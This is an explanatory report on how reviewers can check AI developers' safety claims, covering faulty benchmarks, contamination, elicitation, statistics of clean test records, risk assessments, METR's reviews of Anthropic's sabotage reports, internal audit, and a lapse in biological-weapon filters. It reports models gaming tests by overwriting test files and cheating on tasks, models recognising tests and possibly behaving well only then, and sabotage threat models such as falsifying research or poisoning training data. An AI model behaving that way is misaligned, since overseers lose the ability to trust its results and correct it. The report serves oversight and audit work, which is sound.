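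- In SWE-Lancer, a software-engineering benchmark, an agent could overwrite the files containing the tests. It could score 100% without completing any task.
- OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer. Websites had changed since its release, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section and made one leading agent look 28 points worse than it was.

Errors that hide ability are the more worrying kind when a developer argues that a model is too weak to be dangerous. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that experienced engineers had screened for faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 82 of the problems (59.4%) had material faults. In one,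 the tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution with any other name failed. The 59.4% applies only to problems chosen because a model struggled with them. The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the full set, and there may be more among the problems that OpenAI did not audit.

Faults at that rate can matter when a score is close to a threshold. Anthropic had tested Opus 4.6 on 45 harder problems from the same benchmark, with a threshold of 50%. It reported that the model solved 21.24 problems on average, or 47.2%. If three of the 45 were impossible to pass, the correct figure would be 21.24 out of 42, or 50.6%, which is above the threshold. Anthropic described the 45 problems as valid, but a reviewer would have to check each one to confirm this. A different result would have made little practical difference in this case, because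 Anthropic had already taken the steps it had promised for models past that threshold.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that one too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks (27.4%) to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The agents and engineers disagreed most about tests that were too lax. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. A reviewer who looks only at failed attempts will miss these faults, because lax tests let incorrect solutions pass.

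Automated auditors can now cover far more tasks than people could. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major faults, such as ambiguous instructions or wrong answer keys, in 25.7% of them. The rate ranged from 13.2% for mathematics benchmarks to 42.2% for safety and alignment benchmarks, where about half of the issues concerned scoring. The difference is plausible, because a program can check a number more easily than it can judge whether a reply is harmful.

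However, these rates are estimates from an auditor that makes mistakes. When Wang and colleagues ran it on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, it found 14 of 21 faults that the benchmark's maintainers had independently decided to fix. Ten of its 24 findings had no close match on the maintainers' list, though some of those were probably real faults that the maintainers had missed. In that trial the auditor could also read records of agents attempting the tasks, but in the survey of 168 benchmarks it read only the task files, and the researchers found that it detects fewer issues without the records. The 42.2% for safety benchmarks could therefore be too high or too low. The researchers also checked the auditor on only three benchmarks with known faults, none of which was a safety benchmark.

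Some faults appear only when the scoring software runs, so records of attempts help reviewers find them. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) gives the example of a test that rejects a correct answer because its output is in a different order. The paper's automated auditor gives each finding a confidence score, but an expert still has to decide whether the fault is real. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), two AI judges reviewed the full records, including screenshots, of 150 attempts that benchmarks had marked as failures. They decided whether the agent had really failed, the scoring was wrong, the task was broken or the evidence was insufficient. A reviewer with less time can start with the reference solution. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a proposal for maintaining benchmarks after release, requires that a known-correct solution pass reliably within the benchmark's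 resource limits. If it fails, the fault lies in the task or the scoring. This check needs repeating because tasks that depend on live websites or services can change after an audit.

### Training on the test

If a model saw the test questions or answers during training, its score partly reflects memory. Researchers call this contamination, and it is hard to avoid when a benchmark uses public material, as SWE-bench Verified does.

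OpenAI first noticed the problem when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the release notes of a later version of the software.

OpenAI then searched systematically by giving another model, GPT-5, the details of each problem and up to 15 turns to get three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to reproduce them. All three reproduced the original human fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task after being given little more than its identification number. Because GPT-5 had the answers, it could have revealed them to the other models, so OpenAI had a separate judge model check for this. The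 experiment shows that all three models had been trained on some of the material, but not how many points this added to their scores, so nobody can correct the scores by subtracting those points.

Contamination usually makes a model look more capable than it is, so it is less of a problem for a claim that the model is too weak to be dangerous. It is a serious problem for claims about good behaviour, because a model trained on the exact requests in a refusal test may refuse all of them and still answer a reworded one. A reviewer can check for this by rewording the requests or writing new ones that no developer has seen.

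### Too little effort to draw out ability

A low score may mean that the model cannot do the task, or that the testers did not draw out its full ability, which is known as elicitation. Elicitation can make a large difference even when a company knows its own model well. One of Anthropic's tests asks the model to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 8 hours to make the code 200 times faster and about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. Opus 4.6's best result was 190 times faster with the standard scaffold (the software around the model) and 427 times faster with an experimental one. The same model therefore looked capable of somewhat less than a day's expert work or more than a week's, depending on the scaffold. Both figures are the best of several attempts, so luck may have contributed to the gap.

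Anthropic disclosed both results and concluded that its usual tools were probably holding the model back. If it had run only the standard version, a reviewer could not have learned this from the score. Reviewers should therefore ask for the number of attempts, the tools available and results from more than one scaffold, and ask whether scores were still rising when testing stopped. Reading failed attempts also helps, because a failure caused by a crashed tool is little evidence about the model's ability. Anthropic ran each of its autonomous research tests 30 times and reported the highest score for most of them. This guards against bad luck but not against a poor scaffold, which affects every trial.

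The staff survey had the same problem, though less visibly. Respondents had to predict what three months of better scaffolding would achieve, and someone who has used only today's tools has little evidence to base that prediction on.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, might behave well only during the test. Models sometimes reveal this awareness in their written reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 wrote "Hidden tests will check new behavior" while working on the "edit_only" task, although models taking this benchmark never see the tests.

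Recognizing a test can also affect a model's scores on ability. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. In March 2026, Anthropic corrected Opus 4.6's scores after an improved detector flagged answers that the model had reached in unintended ways, and linked the correction to a blog post on evaluation awareness in BrowseComp. In the version with several agents, the detector flagged 11 answers. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those problems, and the agents solved 8 of them again. The score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%, so the error was hardly material.

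The effect could be much larger on tests of behaviour, because a model can behave well for the length of a test without finding any answers. Reviewers can search the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic therefore also repeated some of its behaviour tests on Opus 4.6 while trying to inhibit the internal activity that represents awareness of being tested. If a model misbehaves more often when researchers suppress this activity, its good behaviour in the ordinary test may have depended on recognising the test. This is not certain, because suppressing the activity can also disturb other parts of the model's processing. Reviewers can also compare behaviour in tests with records of real use, or build tests from real conversations so that they are harder to recognise.

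### What a clean record proves

Safety tests often end with no failures at all, and a developer may be tempted to conclude that failures do not happen. Statistics allows a weaker conclusion. Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of all trials, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

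(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If 300 trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. When the number of trials is large, dividing 3 by it gives nearly the same answer. The 95% means that the method gives a limit at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time, not that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 1%. If the true rate were 1% or higher, 300 trials would produce no failures at most about one time in twenty.

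"No failures in 300 trials" may sound much more reassuring than a limit of 1%, because a model that fails 1% of the time would fail 10,000 times in a million requests. A developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a claim of less than one failure in a thousand, and about three million to support a claim of less than one in a million. Developers seldom report this uncertainty. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

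The same formula applies to Anthropic's survey. Even if the sixteen had been a random sample of the staff and all had clearly answered "unlikely", up to 17% of the staff could still have disagreed. This limit concerns how many people hold an opinion and does not show whether the opinion is right.

The formula also depends on assumptions that AI tests often break. It assumes that trials are independent, but if a developer writes 10 dangerous requests and rewords each one 30 times, the model may treat all 30 versions alike. In the worst case, the developer has 10 independent trials instead of 300, and the limit rises from 1% to 26%. The trials must also resemble real use, but an attacker will search for the rare wording that works and then use it repeatedly. The scoring must catch every failure. If it catches only 70% of them, the limit for 300 clean trials rises to about 1.4%. Finally, the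 developer must report every trial. If the developer fixes each failure and reruns the same requests until no failures remain, the final clean record provides almost no evidence about new requests.

Finally, test results support a conclusion about real use only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real cases but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its failure rate under test is then 0.4%, and it has about a 30% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If it did, the developer would report an upper limit of 1% on its failure rate, half the true rate. A reviewer who knew that the model did not recognise 20% of the tests could divide that limit by 0.2 and get 5%, which is above the true rate. If the reviewer doesn't know how often the model recognises tests, the absence of failures sets no useful limit on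 its failure rate in real use.

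## How can a review find gaps in a risk assessment?

A test result is only one part of the case for calling an AI system acceptably safe. The developer also needs a risk assessment, which sets out what could go wrong, how likely it is, what would prevent it and how much risk is left. Every test in an assessment can be sound even though its authors overlooked the main danger. This invented example shows the usual parts:

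| Part | What the developer states | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The outcome to avoid | A model that staff use in-house sabotages safety research, and a catastrophe follows |
| Pathway | The steps that lead to it | The model falsifies an experiment, staff trust the result, and the company releases an unsafe successor |
| Likelihood | The chance that the model attempts it | 5% |
| Safeguards | What should stop an attempt, and how often it fails | Automated monitoring and human code review each miss 10% of attempts, so both miss 1% |
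| Remaining risk | What is left after the safeguards | One missed attempt in ten ends in catastrophe: 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 20,000 |
| Threshold | The level at which the developer has said it will act | 1 in 10,000 |

The remaining risk is half the threshold, so this developer continues. Anthropic's reasoning has the same parts, but it uses ratings such as "very low" and "low" instead of numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder to check.

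A safety case arranges this material as an argument. It splits a main claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support it, and it must also explain why the smaller claims add up to the main one. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report used eight claims to argue about misalignment, which means that a model has aims or habits its developer did not intend. One claim is that severe misalignment that affects everything a model does, and that Anthropic doesn't know about, is "very unlikely". Another is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the list of threats has no serious gaps. Every risk assessment depends on that premise, and a reviewer can challenge it more easily when it is written down.

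### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who led a British government inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had most likely ignited on a very hot air duct.

BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod drew up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, and it should have identified the danger. Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for more than thirty years. The people involved therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to document what they thought they already knew, when they were supposed to test whether the aircraft was safe.

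A sceptical reader could have found signs of this in the documents. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", so most of the analysis was unfinished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the work without checking it properly. The thirty years of flying were also weaker evidence than they appeared. The RAF added mid-air refuelling only in the 1980s, so the earlier flights were no evidence that it was safe.

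In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objected that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will interpret ambiguous evidence as support. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe. Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases".

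*Assurance 2.0* (2020), by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, proposes keeping the structured argument but requiring its writers to identify counterevidence and defeaters (reasons a claim might be false) explicitly. A defeater can contradict a claim or break the link between the claim and its evidence. For example, "the model misbehaved last week" contradicts a claim of good behaviour. If the defeater is "the model knew it was being tested", a clean test result is still accurate but much less useful as evidence for that claim.

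This only partly answers Leveson, because authors who want their case to succeed can write weak defeaters and then dismiss them. An outsider has less reason to do that, although the QinetiQ episode shows that appointing one is not enough. METR's several reviews of Anthropic's risk arguments show what an outside search for defeaters can find.

### Premises that carry the argument

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that Anthropic's deployed models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and examined nine sabotage pathways. Anthropic also made three general claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable at highly complex tasks, could not reliably cover its tracks on complex tasks,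 and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was very low but complained that it could not tell which evidence mattered most. It wanted the company to identify the evidence that, if wrong, would change Anthropic's conclusion. A reviewer can look for this evidence by removing the premises one at a time and checking whether the conclusion still follows.

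The claim about covering tracks was about complex tasks, but Anthropic also used it to argue that the model had not misled its alignment assessment, the set of tests and investigations meant to reveal misaligned goals. METR objected that behaving well in a test might not be a complex task, so the claim might not cover it. METR rated this a significant issue because Anthropic's argument relied heavily on the alignment assessment. However, experience with earlier models and this model's limited abilities made METR less worried about it.

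METR found another unsupported step in the pathways for sabotaging particular safety research and for poisoning the training data of later models. Anthropic had rated how complex the harmful actions would need to be, but had not explained how it chose the ratings. METR pointed out that the complexity required depends on the company's precautions. If there were none, current systems could conceivably carry out the sabotage.

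Some premises don't appear in an assessment, so METR wrote down the assumptions it expected to rely on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. One assumption on this "assurance checklist" was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on dangerous abilities. Another was that training had not rewarded or penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. Such training could make the reasoning look more innocent than it is.

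Anthropic first answered that the pressure on the model's reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found evidence that this might not have been true, and revised parts of the risk report. This is probably the most valuable result of the pilot, because no reader could have found the error in the text. METR also wanted to check the company's answers for misrepresentation by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but it had managed only one interview by the time it published, which is a weak check on a whole company.

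Anthropic fixed many of the issues before publication. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 and 3. The difference understates the number of fixes, since some of the issues in the published version were new.

### Missing threats and borrowed evidence

Comparing an assessment with its predecessor is an easy way to look for missing threats. Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, had eight pathways where the pilot had nine, because it dropped leaks that sabotage the developer. METR, which completed its review in March 2026, accepted that low risk on all eight would mean low risk overall. The omission may therefore be harmless, but a reviewer should still ask why the pathway was dropped.

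In the pilot, Anthropic listed the facts that its conclusion depended on, including that no other major AI developer used a Claude model at scale. Anthropic left this premise out of the new list, and METR objected, rating the omission significant. If another major developer did start using Claude at scale, the argument about sabotage inside other companies would be much weaker, because that developer might have weaker safeguards, which would give the model more opportunity for sabotage.

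An assessment can also miss a threat because of its scope. Anthropic argued that its staff would notice if misalignment spread between many running copies of the model. METR found this convincing for copies inside Anthropic but not for those that customers ran. Because Anthropic had limited its overall assessment to internal use, the possibility that a problem could start outside the company and spread inside seemed "assumed away without being reasoned about". METR similarly objected that Anthropic had concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, when other stages of training could plausibly cause misalignment too.

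A risk assessment can also rely on evidence from a different system than the one it covers. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to the earlier Opus 4.5 that its alignment was unlikely to be dramatically different. After seeing private information about the changes in training, METR concluded that the older model's behaviour could not offer much assurance about the newer one. It asked for experiments showing that changes of similar size had left behaviour much the same. METR's own tests gave it some reason for doubt, since it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on tasks, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5. METR cautioned that its software and its methods for detecting cheating had differed between the two models, so the counts don't measure how much worse the new model was, but they do make it harder to assume that nothing had changed. A reviewer can find this kind of gap by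 noting the model version and date of each piece of evidence.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". Its main objections were that the alignment assessment might not be sensitive enough, and that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself, relying mainly on a small survey of its staff. METR suggested that Anthropic state which abilities sabotage would require, in terms that someone could test and possibly refute. METR was "uncertain" whether the model could hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

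METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. It also drew on its own measurements and on the model's uneventful public use, as it had in its review of the automated research section. After Anthropic revised its report on 3 March, METR removed two significant and six minor issues, including those about other stages of training, testable abilities and the spread of misalignment from outside. It kept its objection about other AI developers.

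### Safeguards that fail together

The invented developer multiplied 10% by 10% and concluded that its two safeguards would both miss only 1% of attempts. This is correct only if they fail independently. Suppose both depend on the same logging system, which is down during 4% of attempts, and neither safeguard works without it. Each safeguard still misses 10% of attempts overall, so each must miss 6.25% of those that happen while the system is up. The share that both miss is then:

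0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625² = 0.044, or 4.4%

The remaining risk rises from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 4,600, more than twice the threshold, even though the quality of each safeguard is unchanged. A reviewer can look for shared causes by asking which data, software, people and model each safeguard needs in order to work.

METR found that Anthropic's arguments on three of the eight pathways in the Opus 4.6 report relied on the alignment assessment: deliberate underperformance across safety research, poisoned training data and sabotage of government decisions. One undetected flaw in that assessment would weaken all three arguments. METR also recommended using several different language models for important checks, with people verifying the results, because a single model could miss the same problem every time.

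Pieces of evidence can also share a weakness. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic supported its claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment was "very unlikely" with four smaller claims. It judged such misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models and on the alignment assessment, and "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments with deliberately harmful training and on the actual training process. Together, these four claims can justify the stronger conclusion only if each adds something new.

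Suppose a reviewer starts at even odds, and each of four results is three times as likely if the model is well aligned as if it is not. If the results are independent, the odds in favour of good alignment become 3⁴, or 81 to 1, and the chance of misalignment falls to 1.2%. If they all repeat the same information, the odds are only 3 to 1 and the chance of misalignment is 25%. Anthropic's evidence presumably lies between these extremes. The company lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This would weaken the evidence from the alignment assessment, and from experience with earlier models to the extent that it came from similar tests.

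The overall argument depends heavily on the claim, because Anthropic thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if pervasive misalignment did exist. A reviewer with little time should therefore check the claim first.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the August report for METR in October. Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summed up the outcome by saying that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Its feedback led to minor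 changes but changed no conclusions.

Reviewers who have only the text can test its reasoning, but they must take the facts on trust, including whether a safeguard was switched on. Anthropic disclosed a serious error on this point in the same report. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report*, an article for the news site The Next Web, that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. The gap had lasted eleven months, and Anthropic downgraded its February verdict on the risk. The February argument could have been logical and still wrong, because one of its safeguards was not running everywhere.

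### Moving thresholds

A developer can also stay below a threshold by changing it. There may be good reasons for the change, for instance if the old definition was vague or the tests for it no longer work. Between the February and August reports, Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and it listed both changes near the start of the August report. When a threshold changes, a reviewer should apply the old and new definitions to the same model and see whether the conclusion differs. It also helps to know whether the company made the change before or after it saw the results.

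Reinterpretation is harder to notice because the wording can stay the same while the evidence behind it changes. For Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic switched from test scores to its staff survey. Anthropic disclosed this, but a reader who saw only "threshold not reached" in two successive reports would not know that the verdicts were based on different evidence.

By August, the company's evidence on automated research was even weaker. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, notes that Anthropic again rated this risk "low" but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated. A test saturates when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Anthropic's policy defined dramatic acceleration as twice the rate of progress before AI assistance. The company found that its models were improving faster than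 before but judged that the pace had not doubled.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both can be true because a developer sets an early-warning threshold below the level at which it expects disaster, to leave time to respond. Crossing the threshold matters even when the risk is low, because a developer that doesn't notice will not take the steps it has tied to it.

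METR had much better evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) than for its earlier reviews. Anthropic provided data on training, benchmark scores for internal models, its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and interviews with staff. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

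That range includes values both below and above a doubling, so METR could not settle the question with this estimate alone. The estimate also covers progress up to October, whereas the question was about models from July. And if AI caused most but not all of the acceleration, its contribution could be smaller than the total. "Plausible" therefore seems a fair description of the evidence METR could publish. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further and concluded from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold had already been crossed, though she was writing in November about the pace at that time, not in July.

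The result also depends on which models a reviewer counts. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at public models can argue that the trend jumped once and otherwise didn't change. Adding recent internal models raises one estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. An assessment based on released models can therefore be out of date when it is published, because the company is already using better ones.

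Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. Outsiders can see that METR and Anthropic interpret the threshold differently, but they cannot examine most of the evidence to decide who is right.

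## How can a review tell whether safety rules are followed in practice?

Most risk assessments assume that staff follow the company's own rules, such as "no release without a safety sign-off". As in a financial audit, a reviewer checks first whether such a rule would work if everyone followed it, and then whether people do follow it, on time and in every case. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that an auditor who sees only policies and procedures can judge at most whether the rules are well designed. To judge whether staff follow them, the auditor also needs interviews, incident records and other traces of daily work. The paper gives the example of Boeing, which had documented procedures for the 737 MAX, but audits of the actual work found a systematic failure to follow them.

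Suppose an AI developer forbids engineers to release a model until the head of safety has read the results of the required tests and signed a form. An auditor can find faults in the design of this rule just by reading it. The rule doesn't specify which version of the model the tests must cover, so staff could test one version, change it, and release the changed one with a valid signature. If the release software doesn't check for the form, the rule also depends on every engineer remembering it. Both problems would remain even if every form were completed perfectly, so it makes sense to settle the rule's design before testing whether staff follow it.

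### Following one release

The easiest test is an interview. The auditor separately asks the head of safety and the release engineer what happened the last time a model was released. Sometimes this reveals a fault, such as when someone says they fill in the required form only after the release. More often, people describe the rule when they think they are describing what they do.

In a walkthrough, the auditor picks one release and follows it from the first request for tests to the model's launch. At each step, the person responsible shows the auditor the message, file or screen they used. The auditor might learn that the head of safety received only a one-line summary of the test results, written by the team that wanted to release the model. Staff might not have mentioned this in interviews because they didn't think it was odd.

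The auditor then inspects the records. In this example, the tests finished on 3 March, the form is dated 4 March and the model went live on 5 March, which is the right order. The auditor should take the test and launch dates from system logs that the head of safety cannot edit, because the date on the form is weak evidence of when it was filled in.

Because a correctly filed and dated form doesn't show that the decision was sound, the auditor re-performs the control. They take the full test results, apply the company's criteria and decide whether they would sign. Gomez and colleagues also suggest a cryptographic check that the model the company tested is the one it released. The auditor computes a short fingerprint of each model's file, which would change if anything in the file changed. If the fingerprints differ, the company released a different model from the one the head of safety approved.

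Another suggested test is to look for documented cases in which the company's safety rules stopped or substantially changed a release. If the head of safety has never refused to sign, every model may have deserved approval, or the signature may be a formality. Re-performing the closest decisions is probably the best way to tell.

### Fifty-nine forms

One release cannot show how often staff skip the sign-off, so the auditor takes a sample. Suppose the developer made several hundred releases, counting minor updates and models for internal use, and the auditor picks 59 at random and finds a form for every one. By the formula for a clean test record, if 5% of releases lacked a form, the chance of finding none missing in the sample would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. The auditor can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate of missing sign-offs is under 5%. With a sample of 58, that chance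 would be 5.1%, slightly too high for 95% confidence. If there are only 100 releases, a sample of 45 is enough, and if there are only 20, the auditor should check them all.

This result gives only limited assurance, because a rate just under 5% would still mean that 19 of 400 releases had no sign-off, and one of those could be dangerous.

The result also depends on where the sample comes from. If the auditor picks from a folder of completed sign-off forms, every release in the sample will have a form, even if half of all releases do not. The auditor has to sample releases from a record that exists whether or not anyone signed, such as the release software's log, and then look for the matching forms.

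Now suppose all 59 forms are there, but one is dated 4 March, the day before the model went live, and its file was created on 9 March. The simplest response is to count it as a failure, because nobody had signed it when the model was released. With one failure in 59, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 7.8%.

That calculation treats the form as a random error, but someone may have written a false date on purpose. The auditor accepted the other 58 forms partly because their dates looked right, so now has to check those dates against email, calendars and system logs. The auditor should also look beyond the sample at every form the same person signed, and at other releases made under similar deadlines. The findings should go to the board rather than to the manager whose signature is in doubt.

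One innocent explanation could be that the head of safety approved the release in a message on 4 March, then completed the form later using the date of the decision. If that message exists, the control worked but was poorly recorded. If the only evidence is the head of safety's recollection, the auditor cannot tell whether the approval was recorded late or invented, and should report that.

### An audit team inside the company

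An outside reviewer who visits once a year will see few of these records. Gomez and colleagues propose that frontier developers set up internal audit teams, which are already standard in banks, listed companies and public bodies. A chief audit executive leads the team, reports directly to the board, and proposes which parts of the company to audit. The board approves the plan, and the team reports its findings to both the board and management. In principle, internal auditors can see any record and question anyone.

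The proposal has three levels of review. For the release in March, auditors at the model level would check whether the tests the form relies on measured dangerous abilities. At the system level, they would check whether the release software blocks an unsigned model and whether the company would notice misuse afterwards. At the governance level, they would check whether the right person made the decision with the right information and could have refused.

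Governance reviews are the cheapest, and their findings stay valid longest, but Gomez and colleagues warn companies against doing little else. They give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and policies for handling incidents but had not patched known weaknesses, which attackers used in a huge data breach in 2017. Model-level reviews deal with the danger most directly, but they need scarce specialists, and new ways of attacking a model soon make their results out of date.

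Gomez and colleagues favour mixed staffing, with a permanent internal team that brings in outside specialists for particular audits. Employees know the systems and already work inside the company's security perimeter, but outsiders may doubt their impartiality. An outside firm looks more independent, unless it also sells the company advice, but it knows less about how the work is done and may need access to material that would be dangerous if it leaked. With a mixed team, the company can restrict the most sensitive files to its own auditors. However, the two groups can disagree about who is responsible for a finding or for checking the fix.

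It is also hard to decide how often to audit. Companies usually audit their high-risk areas once a year, but major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so three could appear between audits. More frequent audits take safety staff away from their work. Gomez and colleagues suggest annual audits for matters that rarely change, such as who may approve a release, extra reviews after an incident, and continuous automated checks of things like logging and access.

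The case for internal audit is strongest for controls that outsiders rarely test. Outside evaluators have mostly examined what models can do, and Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone checks whether a developer as a whole complies with its own safety framework. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages severe risks adequately.

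But the proposal borrows from other industries, and its sample audit plan and findings are illustrations rather than results from an AI company. Equifax presumably had internal auditors, since it was a listed company, but they did not prevent the breach. A chief audit executive who reports to the board has little power if the board defers to a founder. Because internal auditors report to the company, the public may learn nothing from their work unless the company publishes it or shows it to an outside reviewer.

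### The contractor filters

The biological-weapons filters that were off for Anthropic's contractor traffic for eleven months are classifiers that the company introduced in May 2025. Anthropic planned two layers, one that checks conversations as they happen and a more powerful one that searches them later for attempts to evade the first. It also let some users use a model without the filters. This can be reasonable, since some researchers need unfiltered answers, but it works only if the company knows exactly who is exempt.

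The gap was on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with models and rate their replies. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which quotes the August risk report at length, about 50,000 people had unfiltered access there until April 2026. A setting meant only for internal use had mistakenly turned off both the blocking meant to stop misuse and the logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms".

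Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Anthropic conceded that someone seeking help with a weapon could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, but how its staff discovered it is less clear. In April 2026, the month the gap ended, an outsider told the company about a separate breach on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model, and had used models outside their assigned work. Anthropic may have found the missing filters while investigating this breach, though The Next Web does not connect the two events. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route the contractors used had been open for several weeks.

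Anthropic then had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, scan every message people sent through the platforms during the gap. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to draw harmful answers out of a model. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

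This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the 133 million exchanges might suggest. A check of 30 of the 378 transcripts found no bad ones, but at 95% confidence, up to 34 of the rest could still be bad. This matters because a red-teaming job would have been a good cover for someone who wanted the answers, and Anthropic itself named such a job as a likely way to gain access. The result also depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed. A reviewer could measure that by mixing known harmful messages into the traffic and counting how many the model flagged. Reading a random sample of unflagged exchanges would help much less, because even if 300 were all clean, up to 1% of exchanges, or 1.3 million, could still be harmful.

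A routine control test could have exposed the gap much earlier. An auditor would write a harmless message that should trigger the filter and send it through every route people use to reach a model. On the contractors' platforms, the message would have gone through and left no record. The auditor could also have compared the list of people meant to be exempt from the filters with the accounts that had the setting switched on. Even counting the flagged exchanges might have been enough. The platforms carried about 400,000 exchanges a day, some from people paid to provoke dangerous answers, so months without a single flag should have seemed strange.

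An auditor would have run these tests only if the platforms were on the list of things to test. Anthropic wrote in August that its February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The fault was therefore partly in operation, because someone used an internal setting on outside traffic, and partly in design, because the company had not included that traffic in its assessment. An auditor who tested only the safeguards in the February report would have missed the platforms too. As with the release forms, it is safer to start from an independent source, such as the servers' record of which systems send requests to the model.

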